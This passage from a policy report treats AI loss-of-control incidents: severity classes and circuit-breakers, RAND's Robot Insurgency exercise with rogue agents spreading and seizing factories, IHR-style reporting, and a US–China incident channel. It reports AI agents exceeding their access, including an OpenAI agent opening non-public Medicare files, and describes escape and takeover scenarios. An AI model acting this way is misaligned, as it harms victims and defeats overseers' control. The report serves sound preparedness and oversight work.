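Planning for that case began before any serious incidents. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) worked through three scenarios: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign government that steals a model's weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. In the first, worried employees at the developer don't know whom in government to tell. The paper recommended a staffed hotline, inspectors based inside AI companies, a federal emergency response unit, regular drills and written triggers for a response. A year later, RAND still found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should count as an emergency.

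*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), published in May, sets out three severity classes. It distinguishes a hostile AI, which works against the people trying to stop it, from an accident, such as many AI systems triggering one another faster than anyone can intervene.

| Class | How severe | Response to a hostile AI | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't justify significant limits on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic off-switches, approval by a person |
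| 1 | Justifies significant limits | Shutting down computing power and parts of networks, with other countries' help | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Justifies a widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

Officials would escalate step by step against a hostile AI, and each step would need more senior approval. Class 2 would need approval at the highest political level and near certainty about the threat, because the resulting loss of power, food and medical supplies could affect billions of people. For accidents, Gruetzemacher prefers circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast.

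Circuit-breakers act quickly, which could matter a great deal. If an agent's copies doubled every 53 minutes, as in Palisade's simulation, they would multiply roughly 30-fold in the four hours and 21 minutes between the phone call to Anthropic and the letter, though that rate is probably too fast. But automatic switches can also trip by mistake. Suppose a switch checks a data centre every minute and wrongly shuts it down once in a million checks. One data centre would have a false shutdown about every two years, and 1,000 data centres would together have more than one a day. That might be tolerable if each shutdown lasted a minute, but it would be disastrous if each cut off a city's electricity, so Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2.

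A serious weakness of the classes is that they define severity by the response an incident deserves. An official deciding whether to shut down a cloud region learns only that the incident is Class 1 if a shutdown is justified. The agency would need criteria it could check before choosing a response, such as whether the operator can still stop the agents, how many organisations they have entered and whether they are still spreading. Under such criteria, the Hugging Face attack would probably be Class 0, because the victim and the developer dealt with it themselves. The Super Intelligence Force would be an obvious body to write the criteria.

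The agency also has to decide when to lift the restrictions. If a dormant copy survives, reconnecting the network could start the incident again, much as the Emotet malware returned after its takedown. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete. This would be practical for a data centre, but nobody could check every home computer that way, so officials would sometimes have to reconnect a network without being sure that no copies remain.

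### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND tested how officials might choose between such measures in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who played the President's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

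The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

Before they knew the cause, the players couldn't settle on a response, because the best response to one attacker ruled out the best response to another. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government that mobilised against China and then discovered that a rogue AI was responsible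 would have antagonised the country whose help it most needed.

The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. An agency could prepare all of these in advance. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed the players towards more aggressive measures, so an early estimate of what the attacker could do next might prevent an overreaction.

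Players in every run wanted to strike back once they knew that the attacker was an AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown, because the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad, would have to cooperate. Players in one run pointed out that the AI might have compromised the phone and computer networks they would need to organise a response. The administrators who unplugged their machines in 1988 also had trouble communicating, though the problem was less severe.

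The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. The scenario assumed that an AI could spread this far, and the researchers adjusted the options slightly between runs. No group had a fast and reliable method of attribution, so the exercise can't show how much one would have helped. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players one in future runs. Players in all four runs agreed that the United States couldn't contain a global rogue AI alone, and wanted a private channel to China set up before a crisis began.

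## Sharing warnings between countries

The players in RAND's exercise wanted a private channel to China in place before a crisis began. Governments already have rules for warning one another about disease under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a treaty that WHO administers. The treaty had 196 parties, according to *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020).

### How the health regulations work

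The 1969 version of the International Health Regulations required countries to report mainly cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to *Estimating the prevalence of infectious diseases from under-reported age-dependent compulsorily notification databases* (2017). The rules therefore didn't oblige China to tell WHO when SARS appeared in the south of the country in November 2002, and China didn't officially report the outbreak until February 2003. In 2005, governments agreed on a much broader version, which took effect in June 2007.

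Each country now has a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event, using four questions from the treaty's Annex 2:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

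If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause is both serious and unusual, so the country has to report it before anyone knows whether it spreads. Countries must always report a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from wild virus or a new type of human influenza, whatever the answers. The treaty, which WHO (2023) reprinted with proposed changes, requires countries to notify within 24 hours "of assessment", so the deadline runs from the assessment rather than from the start of the event.

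WHO can also act on news reports or messages from doctors. It asks the country to confirm them, and the country has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the event looks serious enough, WHO's Director-General consults a committee of outside experts and may declare a public health emergency of international concern. The declaration comes with recommendations on travel and trade, but WHO can't force countries to follow them. It also can't fine a country that hides an outbreak or send in inspectors without permission.

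### Why countries report late

WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for details the next day and received them on 3 January. The expert committee met later that month but couldn't agree on whether to declare an emergency, so WHO didn't declare one until 30 January. WHO has also been slow when a country did report. Guinea announced its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and WHO took until August to declare an emergency.

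A country that reports quickly may suffer for it. South Africa told WHO about Omicron on 24 November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. The treaty asks governments that go beyond WHO's advice to give their reasons but doesn't penalise them.

Countries also disagree about what they should get in return for samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Governments settled this for pandemic influenza in 2011 by having manufacturers contribute vaccines and money. They tried to include a similar bargain for other diseases in a new pandemic agreement. Klafki's *Post-Pandemic Reform Discussions in International Health Law* describes the slow negotiations over that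 agreement. Governments adopted it in 2025 but left the terms for sharing samples to a later annex.

In 2022, the United States pushed for changes to WHO's emergency rules (Fletcher, 2022, *United States Fast Tracks Proposal to Change WHO Rules*). *The Road to IHR Reform*, published by TWN, an advocacy group for developing countries, calls the obligations the United States wanted for those countries onerous. Governments agreed on amendments in 2024, but the Trump administration rejected them in 2025 and took the country out of WHO in January 2026. The system has kept working without the United States. ITIJ, a travel-insurance journal, reported in May that WHO had declared an emergency over the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola. A similar treaty for AI would be much harder to run without the United States, because most of the leading developers are based there.

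### Proposals for AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the most ambitious plan to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), he wanted to start with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to check one another's commitments, and finally a global alert system for incidents. According to LB.ua's *Генеральні директори OpenAI та Anthropic закликали ООН створити колективні механізми захисту* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast reporting and for secure channels between governments. Their support matters because their companies would have to supply the reports, but neither man settled in his speech which incidents would count.

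*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that sorts incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that other countries should hear about ("alert") and those that need no international response ("discard"). Like the International Health Regulations, it has a short list of events that always count, even if nobody has been harmed: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. For everything else, assessors consider how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it can be reversed, and whether a near-miss revealed a weakness that other systems share.

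The framework also groups incidents with the same cause. In the invoice fraud, no single false invoice would interest a foreign government, but assessors could count all 350 agents together. They also wouldn't need to know what the operator intended. Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of the framework because people rarely know it at the start, and they note that the health regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

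When its designers tried the framework on ten incidents, they escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three. The escalated cases included a Chinese-linked spying campaign that used Claude, and sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok at about 6,700 images an hour. The paper says grouping raised the deepfakes to the required severity, but also that they didn't reach that level in any single category of harm. The result therefore seems to have depended on the judgement of the assessors, who had also designed the framework.

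Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. These users live in many countries, so a rule based on cross-border harm would require a warning every week. Gomez and colleagues suggest notifying other countries only when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with losses from fraud. That requires a reliable baseline, which hardly anyone outside the AI companies could calculate today.

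*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites both the health regulations and the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident as precedents. Governments wrote the convention after the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union admitted only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Other countries can measure fallout themselves, but they can't easily tell which AI model carried out a computer intrusion.

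| Arrangement | Who notifies | What triggers notice | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health regulations | Mainly the country where the event occurs | Two yeses out of four, or a listed disease | WHO, by questioning the country |
| Nuclear convention | The country responsible for the facility | A release that could affect another country | In practice, other countries' radiation monitors |
| Gomez and colleagues | Developers, through mandatory reports | A listed event, severe cross-border harm or a revealing near-miss | Assessors, who grade the evidence that AI was a cause |
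| Amodei's plan | Governments, through a shared alert system | Safety incidents, not yet defined | Governments, by checking one another |
| US–China channel | Each government | Serious incidents, not yet defined | Nobody so far |

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency channel since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to work on it, but the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser at the time of the trip, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command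 of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in more talks until Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

After President Trump met President Xi in Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". The White House gave no start date and didn't say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

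The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect different kinds of incidents to trigger the channel's use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent accessing websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face would fit Triolo's description if the victim were Chinese, but probably not Chan's.

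Triolo also points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) suggests named contacts at the companies and the responsible agency, with 24-hour emergency phone lines. Without a general federal reporting law, the United States could promise to share with China only the warnings that American companies volunteered or state offices passed on.

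On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the AI dialogue between the United States and China had begun and that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He did not say when their direct alert channel for superintelligence incidents would start or how it would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

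Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump then announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they would be. The channel could still become useful, but the two governments have so far described it only in outline.

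### International bodies that already exist

Ten governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members test models together and compare their methods. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network could help countries confirm that a model has a dangerous ability, but it isn't a warning system, and China isn't a member.

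The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents from news around the world. Like the AI Incident Database, it is limited by what journalists cover. In 2025 the OECD published a voluntary common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. If countries used it, an Australian report would be easier to compare with an American one.

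The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 to assess research, not to pass on urgent warnings. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council in September 2026 that no member could contain the threat alone, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). In July, China launched a rival forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Roytburg says has 29 member countries and no major Western democracies.

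### Who should have reported the Medicare incident

The four questions can be adapted to the case in which an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare portal.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Probably not | It did little known damage |
| Is it unusual or unexpected? | Yes | An American company's agent entered a foreign government's system |
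| Could it spread to other countries? | Yes | It had already crossed a border, and the same model could do this elsewhere |
| Might other countries restrict trade? | Possibly | A government could block the company's products |

Two answers are yes, so somebody should have sent a notification. The health regulations give the main duty to the country where the event occurs. That would be Australia, which didn't know about the incident until OpenAI told it. The regulations also ask countries to pass on evidence of some risks outside their own territory, but only if the risk shows up in people, goods or disease-carrying animals that cross a border. The nuclear convention fits better because it covers accidents involving companies under a country's jurisdiction. Under that rule, the United States would have had to notify Australia.

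Even then, most of the delay would have remained, because it came before OpenAI discovered the access. The official route would also have added three days. If OpenAI had told the US government 72 hours after the discovery, and officials had taken the 48 hours for assessment and 24 for notification that the health regulations allow, Australia would have heard after six days. A direct message from OpenAI could have arrived in three, so companies should warn the victim and their own government at the same time.

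The duty is harder to assign for models with open weights. Suppose the agent had run on model C, A's developer was Chinese and C's was German, and the operator was using a home computer in an unknown country. Only Australia could have reported the incident, and it might have known little more than the time and an internet address. Each country should therefore report whatever evidence it has, even if it can't name the model. An international body could combine the reports. If one of them included the file's hash, the body could look up C's relatives and warn their users. This would work only if every country used the same identification numbers for models.

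### Why a country might stay silent

Every country gains from hearing about other countries' dangerous models, but a country that reports its own may reveal what those models can do, where its monitoring fails or how far ahead it is. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

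A simple calculation shows when silence pays. Suppose two rivals each have one serious incident a year, and a warning is worth 10 to the country that receives it but costs 4 to the country that sends it. If both send warnings, each gains 6 a year. A country that hides its own incident saves 4, but if its rival finds out, the rival stops sending warnings too. If the arrangement has an 80% chance of surviving from each year to the next, it should last another

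0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 years

on average, so being caught costs 4 × 6 = 24. Hiding an incident then pays only if the chance of being caught is below 4 / 24, or about 17%. If the yearly chance of survival is 50%, the arrangement should last only one more year and being caught costs 6. Silence now pays unless the chance of being caught is above 67%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why verification matters more when countries don't expect an arrangement to last. The American and Chinese governments have reason to doubt that one between them would. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A country can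 also hide an escape that happens inside a company's own test environment much more easily than an attack on a foreign hospital, because the hospital will notice the attack.

An AI body could uncover more of the incidents that countries hide if, like WHO, it had the power to act on unofficial reports. If a security company or a victim sent it evidence, it could ask the suspected country for an answer within 24 hours. It could also make countries more willing to report by limiting what a warning has to contain. The time of an attack, the internet addresses and the software flaw are usually enough for defenders to start work, and they reveal little about how to build the model. Governments would also need to promise not to punish a country for reporting promptly, though the travel bans that followed South Africa's report of Omicron suggest that such promises may not hold in an emergency.

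Countries without large AI companies have a different objection. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reports. If those countries shared their logs and received only warnings about models they weren't allowed to buy, they might stop sharing the logs, as Indonesia did with its samples. Free access to software fixes and to testers who could help after an attack would give them a better reason to take part.

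### Starting with allies

Governments could start by sharing warnings with allies. The United States already exchanges secret intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and all five except New Zealand helped found the network of institutes. They could share test results with one another that they would not show China. But their companies still compete, and the Medicare incident involved two of these allies, whose close relations did not speed up OpenAI's warning.

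An allied group would also leave out China, which produces Qwen, and the people all over the world who build on it. To warn them too, the group could send two versions of each warning. If CAISI found that model A could break into a common hospital system, the allies would get the test and the full results so that they could check their own models. Every other country, including China, would get the numbers of A and its known descendants, a short description of the danger, and the software fix.
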